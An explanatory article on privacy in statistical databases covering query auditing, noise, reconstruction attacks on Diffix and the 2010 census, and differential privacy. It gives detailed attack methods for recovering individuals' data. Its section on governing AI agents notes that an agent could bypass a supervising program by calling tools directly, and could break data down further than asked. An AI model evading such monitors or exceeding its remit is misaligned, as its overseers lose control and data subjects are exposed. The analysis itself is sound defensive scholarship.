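- Dates can isolate people too. In AWS's advertising example, users may filter by campaign and date. If only one new person saw a campaign on a given day, moving the start date by a day could add or remove just that person.

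AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* describes how data owners can set any minimum from 2 to 100,000 people per row of results. Owners can also let trusted partners put conditions inside a sum, which makes a group's size hard to define. For example, a partner could add up salaries in one postcode and count everyone else as zero. The total would formally cover thousands of people and pass the minimum, even if only one of them lived in that postcode. The default setting doesn't allow such conditions.

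AWS recommends access budgets and differential privacy to guard against subtraction. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person can affect the answers. But it doesn't currently work with AWS's minimum group sizes or comparison controls, so an owner who chooses it has to give those up.

### Why owners still restrict queries

The strongest argument for restricting queries is that the answers users do get are exact. An approximate payroll total is of little use to an auditor, because it has to match the accounts. In Google's comparison of its two methods, noise changed most of the campaign figures by a few impressions, but it changed one from 142 to 182.

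The rules are also easy to explain, and nobody needs to know statistics to apply them. An employee can understand that the database doesn't answer questions about fewer than ten people, and a manager can check that the setting is on.

Most disclosures that a minimum group size prevents are accidents. Someone who charts average pay by department, sex and grade will often create a group of one without meaning to look up that person's pay. Agents make such accidents more likely, because they run many exploratory queries for an ordinary request and may break the data down further than the user asked. The minimum keeps that person's salary out of the result rows the agent receives, so the agent can't include it in a report by mistake.

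## Can a system remember what each user has been told?

A database that stores its past answers can count how many people two queries have in common. It can also use query auditing, which checks each new query against all the earlier answers and refuses it if the new answer would expose somebody's value.

### Totals as equations

Chin and Özsoyoğlu designed a program called Audit Expert for this in 1982. As Adam and Wortmann describe it, the program treats each answered total as an equation in which every person's secret value is an unknown. It stores the equations in a grid with a row for each answer and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if the person belongs to the group being totaled and 0 if not. The program then simplifies the grid by adding and subtracting rows. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2002) states that the answers reveal somebody's exact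 value if, and only if, some row of the simplified grid has exactly one nonzero entry.

Take four members of the twelve-person college, Adams ($20K), Baker ($15K), Cook ($25K) and Dodd ($15K). A user has already received two totals, $60K for Adams, Baker and Cook, and $50K for Adams, Baker and Dodd:

| | Adams | Baker | Cook | Dodd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

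Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 0, 0, 1, −1, which means that Cook earns $10K more than Dodd. The simplified grid is:

| Adams | Baker | Cook | Dodd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both rows have more than one non-zero entry, so the two answers were safe to give. Now the user asks for the total of Cook's and Dodd's salaries, which is the row 0, 0, 1, 1. Subtracting 0, 0, 1, −1 from it leaves 0, 0, 0, 2, where the only non-zero entry is Dodd's. Cook and Dodd earn $40K together and Cook earns $10K more than Dodd, so Dodd must earn $15K. Audit Expert refuses the query because the answer would let the user work this out.

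It would allow the total for Adams, Cook and Dodd. That answer, $60K, shows that Baker and Dodd earn the same, but the three totals do not determine anyone's salary.

An overlap limit of one person would have blocked the second total because it shares Adams and Baker with the first, even though that total was harmless. The same limit allows all five totals in the attack on Dodd that used groups of three. Audit Expert would answer four of those and refuse the fifth.

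The order of the queries affects which ones the database can answer. Once it has given out the first two totals, it can't release the total for Cook and Dodd while the salaries stay the same. If someone had asked for that total first, the database would have had to refuse one of the others. Chin and Özsoyoğlu showed that choosing which queries to answer, so as to release as much harmless information as possible, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the owner fixes the list of queries in advance, Audit Expert needs much less time and storage and can handle large databases, according to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*.

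For live queries, each check takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of people. With 10,000 employees, that is about 100 million steps, which a modern computer can do in about a second or less. With 10 million customers, it is 100 trillion steps per query.

### Values with known limits

The row test assumes that a secret value could be any number at all, which is rarely true. In an example from Li and colleagues, car models A and C sold 200 units between them, and models A and B sold 4,200. These totals pass the row test. But sales can't be negative, so A sold at most 200, and B must have sold between 4,000 and 4,200. Any guess in that range is within 5 percent of B's secret figure.

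To catch this, the auditor has to calculate the lowest and highest values each person could have, given all the answers and the known limits. Li and colleagues show that this is possible in reasonable time for values that can include fractions, but their bound on the work grows much faster than Audit Expert's and is ten million times as large for 100 people.

Yes-or-no values are harder still. Suppose a column records whether each of four employees, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, has had a disciplinary warning (1 for yes, 0 for no). Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives three counts that pass the row test:

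*x* + *y* + *w* = 1

*y* + *z* = 1

*x* + *z* = 1

The three counts reveal all four secrets. The last two equations show that *x* and *y* are equal. If both were 1, the first count would be at least 2, so both are 0, and *w* and *z* are 1.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) studied this problem and proved that auditing sums of yes-or-no values is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, give a short argument. If the count for a group of three people is 1, exactly one of them is a yes. A list of such counts is a well-known kind of puzzle, and deciding whether the puzzle has any solution is NP-complete. Now add a person who appears in none of the counts. If the puzzle has a solution, this person's value could be 0 or 1, so the counts don't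 determine it. If the puzzle has no solution, no value is possible, and the formal definition treats that as determined. An auditor that was always fast would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. (With a real database the puzzle always has at least one solution, the true data. But the auditor still has to rule out a second one, and that is NP-complete as well.)

This result applies to the worst case, and Li and colleagues point out that standard methods often solve such problems in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also found a fast method for queries that each cover one range, such as everyone aged 30 to 45, but the problem is already hard when queries combine two ranges, such as age and length of service.

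Their other suggestion was an approximate auditor that never gives an unsafe answer but refuses some safe ones. According to Shmatikov, it relies on each person having a counterpart with the opposite value who belongs to exactly the same groups. Swapping the two people's values would leave every answer unchanged, so no one can tell from the answers which of them is the yes.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

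That auditor has to look at the secret values to find the counterparts, so its refusals depend on those values and can reveal them. Suppose three bonuses are *a*, *b* and *c*, in thousands of dollars, and the database has already revealed that the largest is 9. A user asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If the true answer is below 9, giving it would show that *c* is 9, so the auditor refuses. If the true answer is 9, giving it shows only that *a* or *b* is 9, so the auditor allows it. The auditor therefore refuses only when *c* is 9, so refusing also reveals that *c* is 9.

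Shmatikov's slides include two more examples, from Kobbi Nissim. In one, a database gives the sum of three values as 15, then refuses a query for the largest. The largest value would expose someone only if it were 5, since all three would then have to be 5, so the refusal reveals all three values.

The other concerns values between 0 and 100, which could be test scores. The auditor refuses any answer that would narrow someone's score to a range of one point. It refuses to give the total for the first two people, so their scores must both be within one point of 0 or both within one point of 100. It then gives the total for the second and third people, which is 50. The second score therefore can't be near 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. An auditor that keeps no record of its refusals would not detect this disclosure.

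A capable querier who knows the auditor's rule can work backwards from each refusal to get another clue, though few users would think to do this.

### Deciding without looking at the answer

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to stop this leak. The auditor bases each decision only on what the user already has, namely the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. It may not use the true answer to the new query or anything else in the database. Such an auditor is called simulatable because the user could run a copy of it and predict every decision.

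The auditor's refusals provably leak nothing about the database. Let *H* be the queries and answers so far, and let *S* be the set of all databases that fit *H*. As far as the user can tell, the real database could be any member of *S*. The auditor's decision on a new query *q* depends only on *H* and *q*, so it would be the same for every database in *S*. A refusal therefore doesn't rule out any of them or make any of them more likely. The user has learned nothing new about the database, so the same argument applies to the next query.

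The answers themselves could still expose someone, so the auditor checks every answer consistent with *H* and refuses if any of them would expose a value. The true answer is always among those it checks, so any answer it gives is safe.

This blocks some useful answers. In the bonus example, the auditor must always refuse to give the larger of *a* and *b*, because the answer might be below 9. If each of the three people is equally likely to have the top bonus, the refusal is necessary only a third of the time. In Nissim's first example, the auditor must refuse every time because all three values might be equal, however unlikely that is, so nobody can get both the total and the largest value for the same group.

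Ordinary totals are an exception. Audit Expert's refusals already leak nothing because the row test uses only the lists of who is in each group, never the dollar amounts. This holds only if the lists themselves aren't secret, so a group such as "everyone who earns more than $64K" would break it. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, report that an auditor of sums needs to refuse few queries on a large database. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a later method that also avoids leaks through refusals and covers mixtures of sums, largest and smallest values, and deviations.

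### What the record leaves out

These guarantees cover only what the user learned from the database. Adams also knows his own salary, so the total for Adams and Baker tells him what Baker earns. An administrator can account for this by adding the row 1, 0, 0, 0 to Adams's record, and the auditor will then refuse him that total. But an administrator can't enter knowledge they are unaware of, such as something Adams overheard at lunch. Adam and Wortmann rated auditing poorly for protection against outside knowledge because it lets users see totals for groups of only a few people. A minimum group size would help.

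The auditor can also miss a disclosure when the data changes. Suppose Cook's salary rises from $25K to $27K, and the total for Adams, Baker and Cook goes from $60K to $62K. The auditor has to treat her new salary as a new unknown, since the two totals would otherwise contradict each other. Subtracting the old row from the new one leaves two non-zero entries, one for her new salary and one for her old salary, so the new total passes the test. But anyone who has both totals and knows that the other two salaries stayed the same can work out that she got a $2K raise.

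Users can also pool their answers, which defeats separate records for each user, just as it defeats overlap limits. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could work in practice, partly because an owner can't feasibly account for collusion, but they thought it too early to rule the method out.

### Judging an agent's actions in sequence

Proposals for controlling AI agents have returned to the idea that a permitted step can be harmful because of earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each action may be harmless alone, but together they could leak data. The paper also describes earlier systems such as MI9 (2025), which checks whether a single agent's behaviour follows an expected pattern, and Governance-as-a-Service (2025), which mainly checks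 content for problems such as misinformation.

In their own design, each policy is a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, its proposed next step, and a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The function outputs the probability that the next step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A central program combines the probabilities from all the policies and can block the step, ask a person to approve it, or change the agent's course.

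One of the paper's policies gives every piece of data a sensitivity level. When an agent tries to send something outside the company, the policy calculates a score by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the top level of the scale. An agent that has read data up to level 3 on a four-level scale scores 0.75. Another policy stops an agent that has read data on one side of an information barrier, such as a bank's pending deals, from working on the other side. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

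These policies fit the email case well, but they wouldn't stop a manager from working out a colleague's bonus by having the agent read the department's bonus total and then the total without the colleague. The record would contain two permitted reads of the same table, and nothing would have left the company. The most relevant of the paper's eight sample policies requires a check for personal data before the agent reads any, but a departmental total would probably pass that check.

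The design leaves room for a better rule, because a policy can be any fixed function of the history, and Audit Expert's row test could be one. It would need far more memory than the other policies. According to Kaptein and colleagues, most policies need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far and whether a person has given approval. The row test needs a grid that can grow to nearly as many rows as there are people, and it has to keep that grid from one task to the next. But it would meet the condition for simulatable auditing without extra work, because the policy decides before the step runs, when nobody has the new answer yet.

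Other systems label the data instead of recording the agent's actions. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe this approach in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents. Each value carries a label, the label spreads to anything computed from that value, and rules limit where labelled data may go. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that this is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both secrets pieced together from several sources and secrets inferred over several sessions. An agent's saved notes, for example, would still have their labels a week later.

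Labels record where a value came from, not what someone can deduce from it. Both bonus totals are labeled "bonus data", and so is the difference between them. If the rules keep bonus data from managers, managers lose the totals the company wants them to have. If the rules make an exception for totals, the manager receives both and can subtract them on paper. Somebody still has to decide which totals are safe to release together, and the labels don't contain the information needed for that.

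A database auditor is also harder to bypass than a program that supervises agents. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to write code could get around the supervising program, for instance by calling a tool directly. If the auditor is part of the database, every query has to pass through it, even one from an agent the user installed himself.

### Who counts as one user?

An auditor that keeps separate records for each user has to link queries that come from the same person. Suppose a manager starts three agents, and each asks for one of the totals in the four-person example. If the database keeps a record for each session or each agent, it will answer all three. The opposite mistake happens when a data agent connects through one shared account. The auditor treats the whole company as a single user and refuses some people's queries because of what others asked.

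Within a company, this is partly a matter of record-keeping. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering an owner for every agent and recording when one agent delegates work to another. *SARC* (2026), a similar proposal, adds a tree of records showing who was responsible for each action when several agents work together. With such records, the database could count all three queries against the manager, even if one of his agents had asked the finance team's agent for help. It still couldn't detect two managers sharing what they had learned in conversation.

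The safe choice is to keep one record of the answers given to all users, but then everyone draws on the same limited supply. With *n* people in the database, the auditor can give out at most *n* − 1 totals that don't follow from earlier ones, because *n* such totals would determine every value. For a company with 10,000 employees, the limit is 9,999. A table of total pay by department, grade and sex contains 320 totals if there are 20 departments and eight grades. If none of the totals followed from earlier answers, 31 such tables would use up nearly the whole supply until salaries changed. One employee's agent, exploring the data for no particular reason, could leave the payroll team unable to get a figure it needs.

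The choice is even starker on a public website, where a new account may require only an email address. Separate records for each account then offer almost no protection against someone willing to open several.

### Reviewing the logs afterwards

The owner can also answer every permitted query and check the logs later. Kaptein and colleagues note that this is the only option when a company uses an outside agent service that supplies logs but no way to intercept actions.

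Motwani, Nabar and Thomas studied a version of this check in *Auditing SQL Queries* (2008). The reviewer specifies the data that should have stayed secret, then tests whether a batch of answered queries is suspicious given that data. In an earlier paper (2007), they gave an efficient method for one definition of "suspicious" but found that another, which seemed more desirable, made the problem NP-hard.

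Reviewing logs after the fact avoids some of the problems of live auditing. Users can't learn anything from refusals, because the review doesn't refuse queries, and a slow check can run overnight. If an employee complains that a colleague knows her bonus, the reviewer can look for queries that determine it. The reviewer can also test for collusion by merging users' query logs. A company with 500 users has 124,750 possible pairs, which is manageable, but more than 20 million groups of three, so for groups larger than pairs it helps if the reviewer already suspects who is working together.

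A match shows that a user could have deduced the secret, but the user may never have done so. An agent's exploratory queries may have produced the match by accident. The log may contain the subtraction if the company's own agent did it, but it contains only two ordinary totals if the user did it elsewhere.

Reviewing the logs can't undo a disclosure, so its main value is as a deterrent. Employees who know that someone reads the logs have a reason to be careful, because they could lose their jobs, but an anonymous user of a public database has much less to fear.

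## How much noise defeats a patient querier?

Overlap limits and audits refuse dangerous queries and answer the rest exactly. An owner can instead answer almost every query, but with a small error. If the college reports its $194K payroll as $201K, the figure is still good enough for planning, but a snooper who subtracts one such total from another gets a result that is mostly error. However, a user who combines several hundred answers can reduce errors that look large in a single answer.

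### Rounding and random noise

Suppose a database rounds every total to the nearest $10K, so it reports a department's total pay of $92K as $90K. A user who can add dummy records adds an employee paid $1K, then raises that pay to $2K and $3K. The reported total stays at $90K until the dummy's pay reaches $3K, then jumps to $100K because the true total, including the dummy, has reached $95K. The department's real total must therefore be at least $92K and less than $93K. *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) lists adding dummy records among the known attacks.

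The owner could add a random number to each answer instead. The usual measure of its size is the standard deviation, which is roughly its typical distance from zero. If every answer gets fresh noise, the user can repeat the question and take the average, so that the positive and negative errors partly cancel. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average of *m* answers has an error of about

σ / √*m*.

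Averaging 100 repeats of a query reduces noise of 10 to 1. With the individual tracker, subtracting one total from another revealed Dodd's $15K salary. If each total carries noise of $10K, a single subtraction is off by about $14K, nearly as much as the salary. Averaging 100 repeats of each query reduces the error to about $1.4K.

### The same noise for the same question

An obvious defense is to give a repeated query the same noise every time. Denning did this with a method she called random sample queries. The system finds the records that match a query, drops some of them and calculates the answer from the rest. The wording of the query determines which records are dropped, so repeating it gives the same answer. If each record has a 94 percent chance of being kept, the typical error is 2.6 percent for a group of 100 people and less than 1 percent for a group of 700.

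Trackers work badly against this because a small error in a large total is huge compared with one person's value. When Denning tested random trackers on simulated databases, the values they produced for individuals were off by an average of four to six times the true figure.

However, a user can word the same question in many ways. "Men aged 50 or over", "everyone except women and people under 50", and "men aged 50 or over, or pregnant men" all describe the same group. Each wording drops different records, so a user can average the answers. Denning noted that reducing every query to one standard form is intractable. The system could instead derive the noise from the members of the group, which makes the wording irrelevant. But a user can still query women under 20 and all other women separately, add the two answers, do the same with a split by another attribute, and average the sums.

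Denning calculated how many estimates an attacker would need to get one person's value to within 10 percent, if the attacker used a tracker covering half of a 20,000-person database. It would take more than 85,300 estimates if 94 percent of the records stay in, and more than 1.28 million if half do. She concluded that this was enough to stop a manual attack, but that a computer might succeed by generating the queries systematically. A person taking five minutes per query would need about three and a half working years to make 85,300 queries, while a program making one per second would need a day.

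Owners can also combine noise with refusals. *Optimal Disclosure Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* (Duncan and Mukherjee, 2000) gives conditions under which the combination stops a tracker better than either method alone.

### Errors smaller than the square root of n

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) asked more generally how large the errors must be before any such defence can work.

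In their model, each of *n* people has a secret yes or no. A user can name any group of people, and the database reports how many of them have a yes, with some error. The error can be random or chosen to mislead, but its size is limited.

"Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy" proves that if the errors stay well below √*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the database, a user can feasibly compute the secrets of almost everyone by asking about roughly *n*(log *n*)² random groups. A user who could ask about all 2ⁿ possible groups would succeed even against much larger errors, as long as they were a small enough fraction of *n*.

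For a company with 10,000 employees, √*n* is 100. An error of 100 hardly matters in a count of 6,000, but it makes a count within a team of 40 useless.

The attack looks for a set of secrets that fits all the answers. Suppose the college records whether Adams, Baker and Cook have had a disciplinary warning, and every count it gives out may be wrong by up to one. A user asks three questions:

| Group | Reported count | Range for the true count |
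|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Cook | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Baker, Cook | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Adams, Cook | 0 | −1 to 1 |

Adams, Baker and Cook have at least two warnings between them. Baker and Cook have at most one between them, so Adams must have had a warning. Adams and Cook also have at most one between them, so Cook hasn't had one, and Baker must have had the other. The user now knows which of the three have had warnings, even though every reported count was wrong.

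He was lucky that the errors went in revealing directions. If the college had reported the true counts of 2, 1 and 1, the only possibility he could have ruled out is that nobody had a warning. He doesn't need this luck when there are many people and he asks about many random groups.

### The linear program

A linear program is a standard kind of calculation that finds numbers satisfying a long list of sums and limits. The attacker gives each person *i* an unknown value *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1. For each group *q* with reported count *a*, he adds the condition

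*a* − *E* ≤ (sum of *x*ᵢ over the people in *q*) ≤ *a* + *E*,

where *E* is the largest possible error. The program finds values that meet all the conditions, and the attacker rounds each one to 0 or 1. A solution always exists, because the true data meets every condition. Allowing fractions keeps the calculation fast, whereas a search through every combination of 0s and 1s would take far too long.

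The proof shows that a solution can't be far from the truth. Suppose there are 10,000 people, errors are at most 5, and a candidate database is wrong about 1,000 people. A random group includes about half of those 1,000. Some of the candidate's mistakes are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, but its count for the group will typically still differ from the true count by about 16, half the square root of 1,000. (If the mistakes all go the same way, the gap is much larger.) Both counts must be within 5 of the reported answer, so the candidate remains possible only if the gap is 10 or less, which happens about half the time.

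After 20,000 random queries, the chance that none has ruled out the candidate is about 1 in 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible databases, so almost certainly none with that many mistakes remains. Because the linear program allows fractions, it requires a finer version of the same argument.

This gap grows with the square root of the number of mistakes, which is why √*n* appears in the theorem. Once errors of about √*n* are allowed, a candidate that is wrong about a large share of the people may still fit every answer.

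### Fewer queries and wilder errors

Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (2008), reduced the number of queries to *n*. Their attacker chooses the groups by a fixed pattern instead of at random, then calculates each person's secret by adding and subtracting all the answers and dividing by *n*, which also shrinks the errors. Their proof implies that if no answer is off by more than *E*, the attacker is wrong about at most 36*E*² people, however large the database is. With 16,384 people and errors of up to 5, that is at most 900 people, or about 5 percent. The calculation takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, which is almost instant for this many people.

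A database owner might try giving wildly wrong answers to some queries and good answers to the rest. According to Dwork and Yekhanin, an earlier attack using a linear program still works if no more than about 24 percent of the answers are wildly wrong. Their second attack works even if almost half are, and the time needed to reveal one person's secret doesn't depend on the size of the database. But it requires weighted sums, in which some people count many times over, and the errors in the good answers must be very small compared with those weights.

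### Why a cleverer system doesn't help

Denning's figures applied to one control, but Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers every system that answers enough of these queries with small errors. The attacker doesn't need to know how the errors arise, so the linear program still works if the owner repeats the noise, ties it to the members of the group or keeps the method secret.

Dwork and Yekhanin extended such results to published tables and to synthetic data, invented records that reproduce the statistics of real ones. They write that the 2003 theorem disappointed many statisticians, who had hoped to process a database once and then safely get accurate answers to any later question. *SoK* (2026), by winners of a NIST privacy challenge, surveys reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables.

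A data owner can still add more noise or answer fewer questions. Differential privacy does both, by matching the noise to the number of answers. The owner can also stop users from asking about the groups the attack needs. Diffix, the commercial system that QuerySnout attacked, relied partly on this.

### Diffix

Diffix sits between analysts and a database. Its maker, Aircloak, promised unlimited queries with little noise, and reported that the French data protection authority had found that it met the European legal standard for anonymity.

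Diffix adds two layers of noise for each condition in a query. One depends on the wording of the condition, and the other also depends on which people the whole query matches. The same query therefore always gets the same answer. Diffix also forbids OR, which trackers normally use.

Describing a random group of clients usually takes many conditions, and on Diffix those would add too much noise for the linear program to work. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, found a shorter way to describe one. Their queries multiplied each client's ID number by a prime, raised the result to a power and checked one of its digits. That digit is unrelated to anything else about the client, so each formula selects a practically random group.

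The attack on Diffix used a table of real loans from a Czech bank. The attackers knew the ID numbers of 73 clients and wanted to learn which of them had a loan with status C. They sent 3,500 queries, and Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each count. A linear program correctly classified all 73 clients from the noisy counts. It also made no errors on groups of 110, 130 and 142 clients. In simulations with 100 clients and the same noise, about 1,150 queries were enough for 95 percent accuracy, and a laptop solved every linear program in under four seconds.

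*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) shows how the noise itself can reveal private information. Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode, and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have HIV, then repeats the question, leaving out 37-year-olds. If Bob has HIV, both counts cover the same people, so most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other. If he doesn't, the two groups differ by one person and get different noise.

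The attacker then repeats the pair of queries with extra conditions that exclude nobody, such as "age under 200". Bob has HIV if the difference stays about the same each time, and doesn't if it jumps around.

On four real datasets, this attack worked on at least 93 percent of the people, and its inferences were 93 to 97 percent accurate. It took a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries could target 55 percent of the people and was right about 92 percent of the time, so a cap on queries would have to be very low to stop it.

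Cohen and Nissim took part in a bounty programme in which Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack. The company reported that two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both weaknesses. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that doesn't let analysts specify which people a count includes. This removes the control over counts that the linear program relies on, but it also gives honest analysts less flexibility.

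### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Unlike the attackers on Diffix, who chose their own queries, readers of a census get only the tables the census office publishes. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether those tables were safe. Many of these researchers worked for the US Census Bureau, which had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. Most of the tables covered single census blocks, and a block can have just one resident. To protect privacy, the Bureau had swapped some households between locations before counting, but it added no noise to the counts.

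One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table showed that this person was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic. Combining the three tables reconstructs his record, which no single table contained.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The census table of all residents includes exactly one man aged 67 to 69, and so does the table of White residents. A neighbour who knows his age can therefore tell that his census record lists him as White. The other 15 records can be worked out in the same way, and only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

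For the whole country, the researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and an integer program, which is like a linear program but allows only whole numbers. A second program found how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, only one solution was possible. Those blocks tend to be small, but they hold 97 million people. An outsider can run the same check on the published tables and learn which reconstructed records exactly match the Bureau's swapped file.

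That certainty has two limits. The records give ages in 38 bands, and most of the adult bands cover several years. The swapped file also differs slightly from what people wrote on their forms, so even an exact copy can be wrong about someone.

### How much of it was guessing?

The Bureau had reported that 46.48 percent of its reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) estimated how many matches chance alone would produce. They filled simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6 percent of the time. Guessing that each person has the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent,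 not far below the Bureau's figure.

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tried the same simple guess about race on a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new noise. He could guess the race and ethnicity of 98 percent of people with 75 percent accuracy from their addresses alone. The Bureau's attack was equally accurate but covered 85 percent of people and also needed their age and sex. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so a match with one proves little.

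Abowd and colleagues counted the solutions for each block and so answered Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people in blocks with only one. Some doubt about race and ethnicity remains in the other blocks, which hold most of the population, but it is limited. At most 20.1 percent of records nationwide could differ between one solution and another.

Much of the low match rate came from requiring exact ages to match. When the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original census responses, 46.6 percent of records matched on every field, including exact age, but 91.9 percent matched when they used age bands instead.

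The reply to the point about guessing depends on what counts as a breach. If nine residents of a block are White and one is Asian, "White" is a good guess for anyone there, and just as good for a resident who never filled in the form. The census is supposed to reveal that kind of fact. A breach happens when the tables reveal something about a person only because that person's answers went into them. In this block, the Asian resident is the person at risk, and the guess is always wrong about them.

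The researchers therefore looked at people who lived on a block with one solution, differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity, and were each the only person there of their sex and age band. They put names to the records using files that anyone could have bought in 2010.

| Method | Correct guesses of race and ethnicity |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 95% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 21% |
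| Guessing the block's most common answer | 3% |

The last method is bound to fail for people chosen because they differ from the majority, so the 21 percent is a fairer comparison. The gap is still very large. The reconstruction was correct for 560,000 people in this group using the commercial files, and for 2.3 million using perfectly accurate names, addresses and ages.

The critics were right about the population as a whole. In Abowd and colleagues' own results with the commercial files, guessing the most common answer was right 45.9 percent of the time, and the reconstruction was right 41.2 percent of the time. Most people resembled their neighbours, so they lost little privacy through the tables. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) adds that differential privacy doesn't limit raw success rates such as the share of records reconstructed, so those rates can't show whether the Bureau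 needed differential privacy.

For the most exposed group, though, the noise in the 2020 system cut the reconstruction's accuracy to 22 percent, about as accurate as proportional guessing. Moving half of all households to other places cut it only to 76 percent.

### Who would be harmed

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, points out that there is no documented case of an outsider using the ten-yearly census to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that the census asks few sensitive questions and that much of the information it collects is available elsewhere.

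In *Research highlights*, a post on a privacy research blog, Ted describes two studies that suggest otherwise. One shows how comparing reconstructions from successive surveys could reveal young people who had changed the gender they reported. The other shows how public statistics could reveal households in subsidised housing that break the occupancy limits, and a landlord might evict them for this.

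Smaller releases aren't necessarily safe either. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) describes an attack for when many reconstructions fit the released data. The attack lists possible claims, such as "exactly one person in this block is 70", then uses integer programming to prove which of them hold in every reconstruction. An attacker can therefore learn a few facts about individuals with certainty even when most of the data remains uncertain.

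### Which attacks still need an expert

Averaging was always simple, and now takes a short loop in a program. The other attacks took experts to invent, but much less skill to repeat:

| Attack | What took expertise | What a later attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program on noisy counts | The theorem, and a way to describe random groups on Diffix | Published code, and a new description if the query language differs |
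| Using Diffix's noise as a clue | Understanding how Diffix generated its noise | Published code, and a system with the same weakness |
| Census reconstruction | Fifteen researchers, and programs for millions of blocks | Published code, solver software, and a file of names, addresses and ages |

Finding a weakness in an unfamiliar system is still the hardest part, though QuerySnout has automated some of that search. The rest is close to routine. Cohen and Nissim's paper is on a university course's reading list, OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*. The census researchers have published everything needed to rebuild all 308,745,538 records from public tables, and they say doing so takes modest skill for an analyst who knows the tables and the software.

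Good data for linking the records to names is harder to get. Only 37 percent of the commercial records agreed with the census on the person's identity, block, sex and age band.

In 2021, Ruggles and Van Riper thought it implausible that an outsider would invest the enormous time and resources needed to rebuild census records. Their judgement depended on the effort required, much of which the published code has since removed. A 2012 British code of practice, which Cohen and Nissim criticised, made a similar assumption when it asked data owners to protect against a "motivated intruder" with no prior knowledge and no specialist expertise. Such an intruder can now ask a coding agent to write and run the linear program.

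## What does differential privacy guarantee, and when does the budget run out?

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a user sees. A database owner can use it to calculate how much noise a given number of answers needs. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) proposed the definition under the name ε-indistinguishability.

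### The definition

Take any two databases, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except for one person's record. The system adds some randomness to its answers, so either database could produce many different sets of answers. The system is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every possible set of answers *t*,

Pr(*t*, given *x*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*t*, given *x*′).

Here e is about 2.718, and the owner chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more privacy.

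The same bound limits how far the answers can change a user's odds. Suppose a user knows every record in the twelve-person college except whether Dodd has had a disciplinary warning, and he thinks a warning is as likely as not. The answers can multiply his odds by at most e^ε:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Most certain he can become, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
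| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 20 | 485 million times | almost 100% |

These are ceilings, and most answers will move him less.

The definition uses a ratio because a small difference in probability can hide a serious leak. A system that picks one of 10,000 employees at random and publishes that person's whole record exposes somebody every time it runs, yet changing Dodd's record affects the output only one time in 10,000. The ratio rule forbids this system. If Dodd has had no warning, the probability that it publishes a record of her with one is zero. Adding a warning to her record raises that probability to 1 in 10,000, which is more than any multiple of zero.

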